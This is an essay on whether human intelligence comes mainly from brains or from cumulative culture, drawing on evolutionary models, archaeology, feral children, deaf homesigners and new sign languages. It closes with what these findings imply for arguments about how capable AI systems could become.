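Culture can also make genetic change unnecessary. In herding populations, genes spread that let adults digest lactose, the sugar in milk. But Clarke and Heyes (2017) point out in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* that cheese and yoghurt contain little lactose, so inventing them weakened the pressure to evolve that ability. Similarly, culture may once have favoured larger brains by giving people more to learn, then reduced the need for them as people found ways to store knowledge outside their own brains.

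### The start-up problem

Many animals learn from one another, so if culture makes larger brains worth having, we might expect many species to have evolved as humans did. Henrich thinks most of them never begin that process. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal can use it either to work things out alone or to learn from others. He told Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* that an animal gains little by learning from others that don't know much. But animals can't build up much knowledge unless they learn from each other.

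Suppose an ape that learns alone acquires 3 units of useful skill, while an ape that copies acquires 0.8 of what the others know. If the others know K units, copying is better only if 0.8K is more than 3, so K must be more than 3.75. In a group where everyone learns alone, K is 3 and a copier gets only 2.4. Better copying by itself wouldn't give the copier an advantage, because even a perfect copier would get 3 units, the same as an ape that learns alone.

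A lucky start doesn't solve the problem either. If one generation of apes knew 5 units, their children could get 4 by copying, and their grandchildren 3.2. The next generation would get only 2.56, so it would do better to learn alone. To stay at the threshold of 3.75, each generation would have to add 0.75 units to what it had copied.

Henrich thinks several conditions got our ancestors past this point two or three million years ago. The climate began to fluctuate more, which may have brought it closer to the moderate pace of change that favours copying. Our ancestors were already fairly large-brained primates, and they lived on the ground, where they could use their hands for tools. They probably lived in large groups, perhaps of a few hundred, for protection from the savanna's many predators, though Henrich says nobody is sure.

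Large groups help because a copier needs only one individual worth copying. Suppose one ape in 50 happens to learn 5 units on its own. A group of ten has an 18 per cent chance of including such an ape, while a group of 200 has a 98 per cent chance. An ape that copies it gets 4 units instead of 3.

An explanation of something that happened only once is hard to test. Baboons also live on the African savanna in large groups and have capable hands, yet they have built up nothing like human culture. If Henrich's list is right, an ape's larger brain was probably one of the conditions that mattered, so some individual intelligence had to come first.

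### A simulation of brains and knowledge

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues turned this account into a mathematical model. It is a version of the cultural brain hypothesis, which holds that brains grew mainly because they could store and manage useful knowledge, more and more of it learned from others.

Each simulated individual has a brain of size b and an amount of knowledge a, which cannot exceed b. Four traits are genetic: brain size, the chance of learning from others rather than alone, the chance of learning from adults other than the parent, and skill at picking out the adults who know most. Knowledge is not genetic, so every newborn must acquire its own. An individual that learns alone gains knowledge equal, on average, to a fraction ζ of its brain size. One that learns from another gains, on average, a fraction τ of what its teacher knows. With a brain of size 5, a ζ of 0.6 and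 a τ of 0.8, these rules give the numbers in the example above.

A larger brain raises the risk of dying before having children, and knowledge lowers it. The chance of dying is (b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b), where b is brain size, a is the amount of knowledge and λ measures how much knowledge helps survival. An individual with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25 per cent chance of dying early. If λ is 1, filling that brain with knowledge cuts the risk to about 9 per cent, but an individual with a full brain of size 25 has a risk of about 2 per cent. Survival alone therefore never favours a larger brain in this model. Larger brains spread because individuals who know more can have more children and groups that know more can support more members.

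Each run began with 50 groups of ten individuals, who had tiny brains, no knowledge and no tendency to copy. It lasted 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at the length of a human generation, roughly the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Under most conditions, individuals continued to learn mainly on their own. Under a few, brains first grew because individual learning was advantageous. The resulting knowledge made copying worthwhile, copying let knowledge accumulate, and the accumulated knowledge favoured still larger brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted the result as cumulative culture if someone with an average brain had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge alone.

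Runaway growth was most likely under four conditions. Copying had to be very accurate. Individual learning had to be good enough to produce something worth copying, but not so good that copying couldn't compete. Knowledge had to improve survival a good deal. The best-informed individuals had to have only slightly more children than everyone else. If they had many more, the population quickly evolved large brains for learning alone, lost the variation that would have let social learning spread, and often died out.

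When everyone in the model starts out learning alone, cumulative culture appears only if copying is almost perfect. This is a problem for the theory, because it is hard to believe that apes with simple tools copied each other that well. When social learning is already common, copying accuracy (τ) above about 0.85 is enough under a wide range of conditions. Muthukrishna and colleagues say they may have exaggerated the difficulty, because individuals in the model who try to copy can miss a second chance to learn. They also held τ fixed during each run, although they suspect it would rise if it could evolve.

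Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, built a separate simulation and also found that brains and culture can drive each other's growth. This mutual growth was more likely when some learned behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group.

### How well the model fits living primates

Muthukrishna and colleagues treated each run as an imaginary species and compared the patterns among these species with data on real primates. A correlation of 1 means that two traits rise together perfectly, and a negative correlation means that one trait tends to fall as the other rises.

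| Traits compared | Model, species that mainly copy | Model, species that mainly learn alone | Real primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and length of youth | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of youth | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

The match for social learning is weaker than it looks, because closely related species tend to resemble each other and so don't count as independent cases. Correcting for this lowers the primate correlation to 0.36, which means that differences in brain size account for only about 13 per cent of the differences in social learning. The model does worse on length of youth. Muthukrishna and colleagues say the comparison is imperfect because their measure is closer to adolescence, which few animals have.

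Scientists already knew about these correlations, and other theories explain them too. *Shrunken Social Brains?* notes that diet seems to be the main predictor of brain size in primates. The cultural brain hypothesis can accommodate this, because λ can stand for the richness of the food supply. But a theory that can accommodate many results gets less support from each. A better test would be whether, among animals that mostly learn alone, those with larger brains learn less from others, as the hypothesis predicts. Researchers have published little data on such species.

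### Whom to copy

In the simulation, learners can evolve to recognize who knows most. Clarke and Heyes, reviewing Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, doubt that this is so simple in real life. Henrich wants to explain how tools could improve without clever users. But copying improves a tool only if people copy good versions more often than bad ones. If they can tell which version is better, their intelligence partly explains the improvement.

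Clarke and Heyes suggest he could answer that people may prefer to copy those who are older, successful or admired, and that such people may happen to own better tools. But if older people have better tools because they have spent longer improving them by trial and error, much of the improvement comes from individual learning. And if people admire someone for being generous, copying her may make them more generous without giving them better tools.

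Henrich gives Patel the example of bitter cassava, which contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste, but people who eat it still accumulate the poison, and only a much longer process makes it safe. A family that follows the whole process will be healthier and have more children, so neighbours may copy its habits, including its recipe. The recipe could therefore spread without anyone knowing about cyanide. Henrich thinks practices with small benefits could spread this way too, though it might take 1,000 years rather than decades. This explanation works less well for tools that have little effect on their owners' health or success.

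Clarke and Heyes also think that Henrich fails to distinguish four kinds of selection. People may copy good tools more than bad ones. Genes may spread because they suit surroundings that culture has changed, as with the small gut. People may convert to a whole way of life, such as a religion. Or one group may replace another, so that its genes spread along with its customs. Conversion and replacement have very different genetic effects, because converts keep their own genes. A culture that spread mainly by conversion therefore wouldn't have produced much genetic competition between groups, so Henrich can't assume that every successful culture helped shape human brains.

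They also complain that he never defines "cultural learning" precisely. He describes it partly as actively seeking information from others, but young rats do this when they look for a feeding adult and eat whatever it is eating. They ask why he treats the human ability to learn from others as genetic, when his own theory suggests that culture could have produced it. If Heyes is right that it did, people may have overcome the start-up problem partly by inventing better ways to learn.

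### What the tools and skulls show

Archaeologists can look for evidence of cumulative culture by counting the steps it took to make a tool. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, did this for stone tools from across the whole archaeological record. To estimate how complex a tool individuals could make without cumulative culture, they used tools made by other primates, attempts by people with no stoneworking experience, and flakes struck at random.

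According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), these comparison cases took between one and six steps, as did the tools our ancestors made before about 1.8 million years ago. Tools from then until about 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps, and later ones took up to 18.

Our ancestors therefore probably relied on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago, but they could have started much earlier. Wooden tools and recipes rarely leave traces. The inexperienced stoneworkers also had modern brains, so they may have invented techniques that an early human couldn't have invented alone.

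Toolmaking is far older. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make stone tools. Early humans may have passed on this knowledge for roughly a million years without improving it much, although they could also have left a record without long gaps if they had often reinvented toolmaking.

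Brains grew in two main periods, from about 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, according to *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022). The first period came long before tools clearly exceeded what an individual could invent. This fits the simulation, where brains begin to grow because this helps individuals learn on their own. The second period overlaps with the rise in complex tools, but the dates are too rough to show whether the brains or the tools changed first.

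*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* looks at how people must have passed on each of 103 Stone Age skills and customs. It finds that new skills and more elaborate ways of teaching developed together, and that people could probably explain things to each other by 600,000 years ago, perhaps with a mixture of gestures and words. Ways of teaching can improve without genetic change, so culture could sometimes have changed first. However, the study relies on modern archaeologists' judgement of how hard each skill was to learn.

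The same difficulty arises even with a single bone. By 1.42 million years ago, *Homo erectus* had a small projection on a bone in the palm that steadies the hand when it grips something heavy. Large hand-axes had appeared a few hundred thousand years earlier. Using them may have favoured people with stronger hands, or stronger hands may have come first and made hand-axes practical. Key calls this a "chicken and egg" problem and thinks it will be hard to resolve without more detailed evidence.

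### Have human brains shrunk?

Many researchers think human brains shrank as farming, cities and writing appeared, although we might expect them to have kept growing if culture enlarged brains by giving people more to learn. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease over the last 10,000 years at about 10 per cent, or 100 to 150 millilitres. *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that this is more than smaller bodies would explain. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues dated the change to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that brains shrank because people in large, cooperative societies could rely more on one another, and pointed to similar trends in ants.

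In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) rejected the claim that human brains shrank 3,000 years ago. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas release *No, human brain did not shrink 3000 years ago*, more than half of the 987 skulls in DeSilva's data were from the last 100 years. Only 23 came from the crucial period, and they came from places as far apart as England, China, Mali and Algeria. According to LJMU's *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size*, Villmoare and Grabowski found no decrease in brain size in any period since our species appeared. DeSilva's team has stood by its result.

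The small number of skulls is probably less of a problem than their mixed origins. Individual brain volumes typically differ from the average by 100 to 150 millilitres, so the average of 23 skulls from one population should usually be within about 50 millilitres of that population's true average. That is accurate enough to detect a decrease of the claimed size. But average brain size varies between populations, so combining skulls from different places could produce an apparent decrease that didn't happen in any one population.

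If brains did shrink, the argument from constancy becomes stronger, because human power grew enormously while brains were getting smaller. But a smaller brain may be just as capable if it uses its tissue more efficiently. The shrinkage may also have nothing to do with farming or cities. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model in which brains reach their largest size about 180,000 years ago and then shrink by about 20 grams.

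Comparisons with Neanderthals are just as uncertain. Henrich told Patel that Neanderthals had larger brains but lived in smaller groups, and that the people who spread across Eurasia about 70,000 years ago might have been individually less able than them. But which species had larger brains depends on which Neanderthals we count. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 millilitres for 29 early modern humans, 1,415 for Neanderthals overall, and 1,567 for ten mostly later Neanderthals.

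Henrich's case for culture is clearer in the Arctic, where both the Inuit and the Dorset were modern humans. The Inuit spread from Alaska to Greenland with bows, dog sleds, whaling boats and customs that kept distant communities in touch. They wiped out the Dorset, who had probably lost some of their technology after their communities drifted apart.

### Why larger brains were worth having

Our ancestors' brains grew a great deal over the last two million years. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes this growth as evidence that greater intelligence brings large benefits. His argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. Natural selection will keep the saving and the brain will shrink if more thinking would bring little benefit, but the brain may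 grow if more thinking is still valuable.

Human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees'. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how brains worked had made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, and that the benefits of more thinking hadn't fallen off sharply. He also points out that this increase is fairly modest. Our ancestors became human without a hundredfold increase in brain size, so an AI might also become much more capable without a vast increase in computing power.

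He admits that this evidence can't show how large the benefits were, and that they may have levelled off more recently. The evidence also doesn't support his stronger claim that each addition to the brain was worth more than the one before.

A growing stock of culture could have made larger brains worthwhile without any improvement in how they worked, just as someone who keeps buying books eventually needs a second bookcase, even if it is no better than the first. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, brains grow because there is more to learn. The parameters ζ and τ stay the same throughout each run, so a given amount of brain never becomes better at solving problems or copying accurately.

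A better diet could also have let our ancestors support larger brains, even if the benefits of a larger brain hadn't increased. Similarly, people who get richer often buy larger houses, even if an extra room is no more useful to them than before.

The archaeological dates give each explanation some support. Tools from the first period of brain growth show no clear sign of cumulative culture, so individual problem-solving or a better diet seems a more likely cause. Culture is a better candidate for the second period, when tools became much more complex.

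If culture was the main cause, a mind able to learn more than ours could still benefit from it, because there is already far more written knowledge than one person can learn. But brain growth would then be weaker evidence that such a mind would be much better than people at making discoveries.

### Does the order matter for AI?

Chimpanzees have traditions and can solve problems, so the ancestor we share with them could probably do both. Neither culture nor intelligence clearly came first, but cumulative culture needed some individual learning before it could begin, because somebody had to discover the first things worth copying. Whether culture caused most of the later growth in human brains is still unresolved.

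The argument about AI mostly doesn't depend on whether our ancestors acquired culture or intelligence first. An AI has no start-up problem, because people already know a great deal that it can copy. If it could copy 80% of what people know about a subject, learning alone would be better only if it could discover more than that by itself, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Developers can also enlarge a model and train it on more text at the same time, so neither intelligence nor culture has to come first.

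The order matters less than whether a better capacity for culture would still bring large gains. Yudkowsky considers a version of the middle view in which it wouldn't. People can share only a small part of what they know, perhaps 1 per cent of what copies of an AI could share. But going from no sharing to 1 per cent might have multiplied human power more than going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent could. In that case, a thousand AIs that shared everything might still lose to a hundred million people who shared a little.

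Against this, he asks why printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, if the main benefit came from being able to share knowledge at all. Those apparent gains suggest that better sharing can still be very valuable. But printing improved sharing without improving people's brains, and anyone who could read could benefit from it.

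## What minds are like without culture or language

Brains and culture developed together for two million years, so it is hard to tell from fossils and tools what each contributed. People who had modern human brains but grew up with little access to culture offer another kind of evidence. Chollet, who thinks most human intelligence lies outside the brain, cites feral children. In a passage that the MIRI reply quotes, he writes that they become "effectively animals" and can't acquire language or human behaviour when they return to civilization.

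Yudkowsky answers by comparing culture to light. In the 1960s the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of a kitten closed for its first few months. The eye was healthy, but the kitten could barely see with it afterwards because the visual part of its brain hadn't developed normally. This doesn't mean that the ability to see is stored in light. A species can evolve to rely on something that is always present in its environment, and human children have always grown up around other people.

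Yudkowsky adds that if one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, a workaround would probably have evolved, such as a retina that sends the brain simple made-up shapes. Retinas already do something similar before birth, producing waves of activity that help wire up the visual system. Engineers might also find solutions that evolution can't reach, as they did with wheels, which no animal has evolved.

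This is a good answer to Chollet's inference, but it doesn't show that culture works like light. Almost any varied scene is enough for a visual system to develop, and the scene contains no instructions for seeing. A child who learns to count, by contrast, is learning something that people had to invent. Culture may therefore switch on some abilities that are already in the brain and supply others from outside. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to find people who missed some part of culture and see whether they create it for themselves.

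### Victor and Genie

The best-known feral child, Victor, came out of the woods in Aveyron, in southern France, in January 1800, when he was about 12. He didn't speak. Jean Itard, a doctor at the institute for the deaf in Paris, noticed that he ignored a pistol shot but turned at the crack of a walnut. Itard taught him for about five years. Victor learned to recognize and arrange written words, follow simple requests and help around the house. When a piece of chalk became too short to hold, he made a holder for it from an old kitchen tool. But he never learned to say more than a few words.

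Genie, as researchers called her, was 13 when the authorities in Los Angeles found her in 1970. Her father had kept her in a bedroom since before she was two, tied to a child's toilet seat for much of the day, and beat her for making noise. Over the next few years she learned hundreds of words and combined them to say new things. She could describe her father hitting her with a piece of wood, so she had remembered events from before she could talk. The linguist Susan Curtiss studied her and found that her grammar stayed very limited, although she did well on some tests that needed no language, such as recognizing faces in incomplete pictures. Her progress largely ended after funding for the research stopped and she moved through a series of foster homes, where she was abused again.

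Both children learned more than they could have if Chollet's description were right, but neither learned to talk normally, and nobody can say how much of that failure was due to a lack of culture. Philippe Pinel, a leading French physician, thought Victor had been disabled from birth, and the psychologist Uta Frith later suggested that he was autistic. His family might have abandoned him because of his disability. A doctor had told Genie's parents that she was probably disabled, though Curtiss doubted this because Genie's test scores rose steadily. Beatings, poor food and years of isolation could also have harmed Genie's development, even if she had heard plenty of speech.

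Stories about children raised by animals are worse evidence. The most famous, about two Indian girls called Amala and Kamala, rests mainly on one missionary's account, and later investigators thought he had invented much of it.

### Learning a first language late

Many deaf children grow up without a language but with food, affection and company, so they provide much better evidence. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, reports that at least 90 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents, very few of whom already know a sign language. Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth develop language on the usual schedule, so deafness itself doesn't explain the difficulties of children who are exposed to language late.

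Rachel Mayberry, who studies language and the brain, has investigated these difficulties for decades. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* sums up her group's findings: the later people learn a first language, the worse they do in that language and in any they learn afterwards. Mayberry also compared deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language (ASL) late. Those who had lost their hearing after learning to speak did much better than those who had learned almost no language before ASL, so late learning alone isn't the cause.

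She and Elizabeth Lock also tested people's English. *The influence of language deprivation in early childhood on L2 processing* reports that deaf people who had signed from birth did about as well as hearing people whose first language was another spoken one. Deaf people who had learned to sign late did significantly worse than either group. An early language, whether signed or spoken, seems to help with later ones.

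The effects also appear in larger samples and in the brain. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* tested more than 600 deaf schoolchildren and found that those who had entered a signing school later, especially after age 12, scored lower on grammar and on reasoning by analogy. The analogy test was in sign language, so the lower scores may partly reflect weaker language rather than weaker reasoning. *Effects of Early Language Deprivation on Brain Connectivity* compared 24 people who had used a language from birth, half of them deaf, with three deaf adults who had experienced very little language as children. All three had unusual connections in a pathway that links the brain's main language areas. The 12 deaf people who had signed from birth did not, which suggests that deafness alone wasn't the cause, though three people is a very small group.

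This evidence fits Yudkowsky's comparison well. The brain needs some language early in life, just as it needs some light, and many languages can meet that need.

### Counting without number words

Deaf people who have no access to a language make up gestures, called homesigns, to communicate with their families. Homesigns can have some of the structure of a language even when one child invents them. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* followed a Nicaraguan boy called Julio from age seven to twelve. He came to use different handshapes for events that someone caused and events that just happened, although he had learned very little of any sign language.

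Studies of adult homesigners can show whether living among people who count, shop and work for wages is enough to teach someone to count. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29. All four had paid jobs, and they did as well as their hearing siblings and friends at imagining objects rotating. They recognized coins and notes and could tell which of two notes was worth more.

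They could also tell people roughly how many things they had seen. One man described a cartoon of ten sheep by holding up nine fingers. The researchers showed the homesigners cards with up to 20 objects, with no time limit. The homesigners always got one, two and three right. On larger sets they gave the exact number only 44 per cent of the time, though their answers were usually close.

To check whether the homesigners realized that the researchers wanted exact numbers, the experimenter put objects in a box, held up that many fingers and then added one, removed one, stirred them or left them alone. When the number stayed the same, the homesigners gave the original answer 97 per cent of the time. When it changed, they always gave a different answer, and nearly always adjusted it in the right direction. They understood that adding an object changes the number, but they had no reliable way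 to work out the new one.

In further tests, the homesigners had to match a number of counters or knocks on the fist without using any gesture for the number. They were right 93 per cent of the time for one to three items and 33 per cent of the time for larger sets. On the larger sets, four hearing Nicaraguans who had never gone to school scored 91 per cent, and two deaf users of ASL scored 94 per cent. Neither deafness nor lack of schooling therefore explains the results of the homesigners, who, unlike both comparison groups, didn't count.

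Four people can't show how common this is, but other evidence points the same way. The Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia, vary widely in how far they can count. *Exact number concepts depend on language* found that Tsimane' adults could match sets exactly only up to the highest number they could count to. Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas later tested 30 deaf Nicaraguans, some of whom had learned a fixed series of number signs. They found that an unconventional series was enough for keeping track of exact numbers, and that people could learn to do this as adults.

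Counting therefore seems to work less like sight than grammar does, because people need to be given a counting system but don't need to receive it in childhood. The system needn't be made of words either. Spaepen and colleagues point out that tally marks or an abacus might serve the same purpose. Most researchers have assumed that people can keep track of up to three things without language, and the homesigners could. But *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) reports that a late first language affects even this ability in deaf children, so it may develop more slowly without language.

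### A new language in Managua

Mind Matters' *The “superintelligent AI myth”* raises a problem for Chollet. If people need a culture to develop their intelligence, where did the first culture come from? Nobody observed the first culture begin, but researchers did observe the start of a new language.

Before the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua stayed at home and rarely met one another. Then a special-education school in Managua expanded, and a vocational school opened in 1981. Sources disagree about the early enrolment, but *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* counts 251 deaf students by 1983. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish. Outside lessons, the children signed to one another, using gestures from home and new ones they came to share. Within a few years they had the beginnings of Nicaraguan Sign Language. New children arrived every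 year, learned it from the older ones and changed it.

Their changes spread to younger children but hardly at all to adults, so the youngest signers became the most fluent. Researchers could therefore study the history of the language by comparing signers of different ages. *Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) compared 30 signers, ten from each of three cohorts. All had started signing by the age of six, the first cohort before 1984, the second between 1984 and 1993, and the third after 1993.

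The signers watched a cartoon and retold it to a friend. The psychologist Siegal describes a scene in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and wobbles down a steep road. A single hand gesture can show the wobbling and the descent together. Languages usually split such an event into manner and direction, as English does in "rolling down". The researchers counted how often people expressed the two together and how often one after the other. They also recorded the gestures of ten hearing Nicaraguans who told the story in Spanish.

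| Group | Manner and direction together | Manner and direction in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing people's gestures | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort of signers | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort | 38% | 73% |

(Some expressions did both, so the rows for the later cohorts add up to more than 100 per cent.)

The children didn't copy this way of splitting up events from the gestures around them. At first it made the language less clear, because "roll, descend" could mean that the cat rolled and then went down. Some signers avoided the ambiguity by repeating the first sign, so "roll descend roll" meant that both happened at once. Hearing people never used this pattern in their gestures. The signers also used it for other things, as in "climb pipe climb", and could put one such phrase inside another.

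The comparison with hearing people isn't quite fair, since they were talking and didn't have to tell the story through gestures alone. The difference between the first two cohorts is better evidence, because both relied entirely on signs. Zanna Clay and colleagues (2014) later found something similar in hearing people who had to mime such events without speaking. Four-year-olds separated manner and direction more than 12-year-olds or adults did.

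Splitting events into parts isn't always an improvement, since many mature sign languages also combine several meanings in one movement. But deaf children learning ASL often begin by separating what adults express together, so the tendency to split seems to come from the children rather than the languages they learn.

Later learners added other devices. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* asked eight signers from the first cohort and ten from the second to describe short films with two or three characters. Both groups told the stories from about the same number of points of view, but the second cohort more often used positions in space to show switches between characters.

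Nicaraguan Sign Language looks like a small example of cumulative culture. Children learned from others, changed what they had learned and passed on something that no isolated homesigner is known to have invented. Progress on any one feature could still stop quickly, since by the measure in the table, the second cohort made a large change and the third made none.

### Understanding mistaken beliefs

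The first cohort had a working language and years of experience with other people, but their language initially had few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking. Psychologists could therefore ask whether people need such words to understand that someone else is mistaken.

The usual test is a story about a hidden object. The psychologist Jennie Pyers and Senghas used a version in Nicaragua that was mostly pictures, according to Scientific American. Two boys put a toy under a bed. One leaves, and the other moves it. The participant then chooses a final picture, in which the boy who left looks either under the bed or in the toy's new place. According to Begby, in a similar test from 1983 no children aged three to four passed reliably, but 86 per cent of those aged six to nine did.

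Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested adult and adolescent signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language over two years. Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few signs for mental states and did badly on a false-belief test. Some signers' language developed during the study, and their understanding of false beliefs improved too. A lasting difference between the cohorts is therefore less likely to explain the results, but people who learn new signs probably also have more conversations, which could explain some of the improvement.

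Begby doubts that people who fail these tests have trouble understanding others. Homesigners make sure that someone is looking before they gesture, and they repeat or change a gesture when the other person seems not to understand. This seems to require some idea of what other people know. Begby also warns that wrongly describing deaf people as socially impaired could stigmatize them.

Other experiments suggest that some kinds of social understanding depend on language less than others. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, found that adult homesigners could work out what another person could see but had difficulty with false beliefs. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, tested 35 deaf young people in Peru, and 34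 passed a test about an out-of-date photograph. In such a test, someone photographs an object and then moves it, and the participant has to say where it is in the picture. The logic is much the same as in the story about the toy, except that nobody has a mistaken belief. Success on the false-belief test, by contrast, varied with language experience, so the difficulty there probably wasn't just with following the story.

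Researchers still disagree about how language affects people's understanding of other minds. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reports that vocabulary and an understanding of sentences such as "she thinks that it rained" predict deaf children's scores on false-belief tests, even tests that use very little language. But *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) reviews mixed results, including a study of young adults in which neither signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted how well they understood other minds. The best-supported conclusion is that language helps people reason explicitly about mistaken beliefs. The evidence gives little reason to think that people without language are unaware that others have minds.

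### Finding an object to the left of a red wall

Pyers and her colleagues then asked whether language affects how people find their way. *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition* (Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues, 2010) compared two cohorts of Nicaraguan signers who had learned the language at the same age but about ten years apart. The second cohort had more consistent ways of signing spatial relations, including left and right.

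In one task, the researchers hid an object in a corner of a small room with one red wall, then blindfolded the participant and turned them around until they lost their sense of direction. To find the object, the participant had to remember, for example, that it was to the left of the red wall. In another task, the researchers hid the object in a small model of the room and rotated the model while the participant couldn't see.

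The second cohort did better on both tasks. Medical Xpress' *Researchers Find Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010) quotes Pyers as saying that the younger signers did as well as the average college student, while the older ones did worse than college students but better than children. Signers who were consistent about left and right did better in the full-sized room, while those who consistently signed which object was the reference point did better with the model. Because each task was linked to a different language skill, it is harder to explain the results by saying that one cohort was simply better at tests.

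Gentner, Ozyurek and colleagues studied homesigning children in Istanbul (*Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, 2013). The children's gestures didn't express where objects were relative to one another, and the children did worse than hearing children at matching positions between two arrangements.

But *Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language* found that people who had learned Turkish Sign Language late remembered left and right in pictures as accurately as people who had used it from birth. Their memory also didn't depend on how, or how often, they described the positions. Unlike Nicaragua's first cohort, these late signers had learned a mature language with good ways of expressing left and right. Having such signs may matter more than learning them early. Remembering a picture is also easier than getting one's bearings after being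 spun around.

### A signing village in the Negev

Another new sign language arose without a school in Al-Sayyid, a Bedouin village of about 3,500 people in Israel's Negev desert. An inherited form of deafness appeared in one family there in the 1930s and spread as relatives married. By the early 2000s, about 150 villagers were deaf. Many hearing villagers also sign, so deaf children there see signing from infancy, while the first deaf children in Managua mostly met other signers at school.

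Wendy Sandler, Irit Meir, Carol Padden and Mark Aronoff reported in 2005 that second-generation signers had already settled on a regular word order, with the verb last, as in "woman apple eat". The local Arabic and Hebrew both put the verb before the object, so the signers hadn't simply borrowed their order from either language. They also had little or no contact with Israeli Sign Language, whose word order varies more.

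Other features developed more slowly. Spoken languages build words from a limited set of sounds that mean nothing by themselves, and most established sign languages similarly build signs from a limited set of handshapes, positions and movements. The researchers found little evidence of such a system in the early generations at Al-Sayyid, where families sometimes formed the same sign in quite different ways.

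Meir and her colleagues have suggested that the community affects which features of a sign language develop first. Villagers who have known one another all their lives can understand a vague or unusual sign, but strangers at a school need shared rules. That would also help explain why the language in Managua changed so much in ten years. Researchers have only a few new sign languages to compare, so they can't easily separate the effect of the community from those of age and chance.

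### What the children needed from others

The two sign languages are good evidence that the capacity for culture lies partly in human minds. Nobody taught the children in Managua to split events into parts, or the people of Al-Sayyid to put the verb last. Wild chimpanzees have lived in communities for millions of years, and no one has seen them develop anything comparable. This supports the first claim in Yudkowsky's reply, that a mental difference explains why humans have cumulative culture and chimpanzees don't.

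But these languages required more than a human mind. Homesigners have the same kind of brain, yet after 20 years or more their systems are still much simpler than the one the children in Managua built together. Some of the most important changes to the Managua system came only with a second group of children.

Those changes don't seem to have depended on general intelligence. A 16-year-old reasons better than a six-year-old in most ways, yet the younger signers made and learned changes that the older ones never fully picked up. This fits better with Tomasello's view that children have special abilities for culture than with the view that the capacity is mostly general intelligence. It counts less against Heyes's view that children learn many social skills from other people, because her account also allows for some inherited differences in how children learn.

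The evidence on counting supports the critics more clearly. The four homesigners worked, handled money and watched other people use numbers every day, but none of them developed a reliable way to count to ten. Adults who count easily owe much of that ability to people who lived long ago, though they may think of it as part of their own intelligence. Comparisons between educated humans and chimpanzees therefore exaggerate how much of the difference comes from brains.

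An AI that learns from human writing learns counting along with other human inventions. The homesigners' difficulties don't rule out a more capable mind inventing something equally useful alone. People with brains much like theirs invented counting, though nobody knows how many people it took or how long.

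## Whether one AI system can do the work of a civilization

Building a modern economy took many people, and inventing counting may have too. A defender of the argument from chimpanzees can accept this and still expect one AI system to outdo humanity, because one system can contain many minds. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model, give them different tasks and let them use each other's results. Copies that share an aim count as a single AI system, but they may be able to accumulate knowledge as a society does.

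### Copying, sharing and multiplying

People take a long time to learn what their elders know. Henrich told Patel in their 2025 conversation that men in hunter-gatherer societies run fastest in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40. At 18, hunters don't yet bring home enough to feed themselves. If a good hunter needs 20 years of practice, 100 good hunters need a combined 2,000 years, and the next generation has to start again. A company only has to train an AI model once, because it can then copy the trained model.

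Patel considered future AIs that can do any job a person can do on a computer. They could copy everything they know, send each other their brain states instead of talking, and multiply to any number. He argued that this could make them better than people at cultural learning by as much as people surpass other primates. He said that to an AI that could keep the whole internet in view, we would look like the people of Tasmania, who lived cut off from everyone else for thousands of years.

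He applied the same idea to companies. Nobody knows how to copy SpaceX, and even a very good company tends to lose its culture as people leave. If its staff were all AIs, the owner could save the company at its best, make 1,000 copies and set them to work on every hardware problem in the world.

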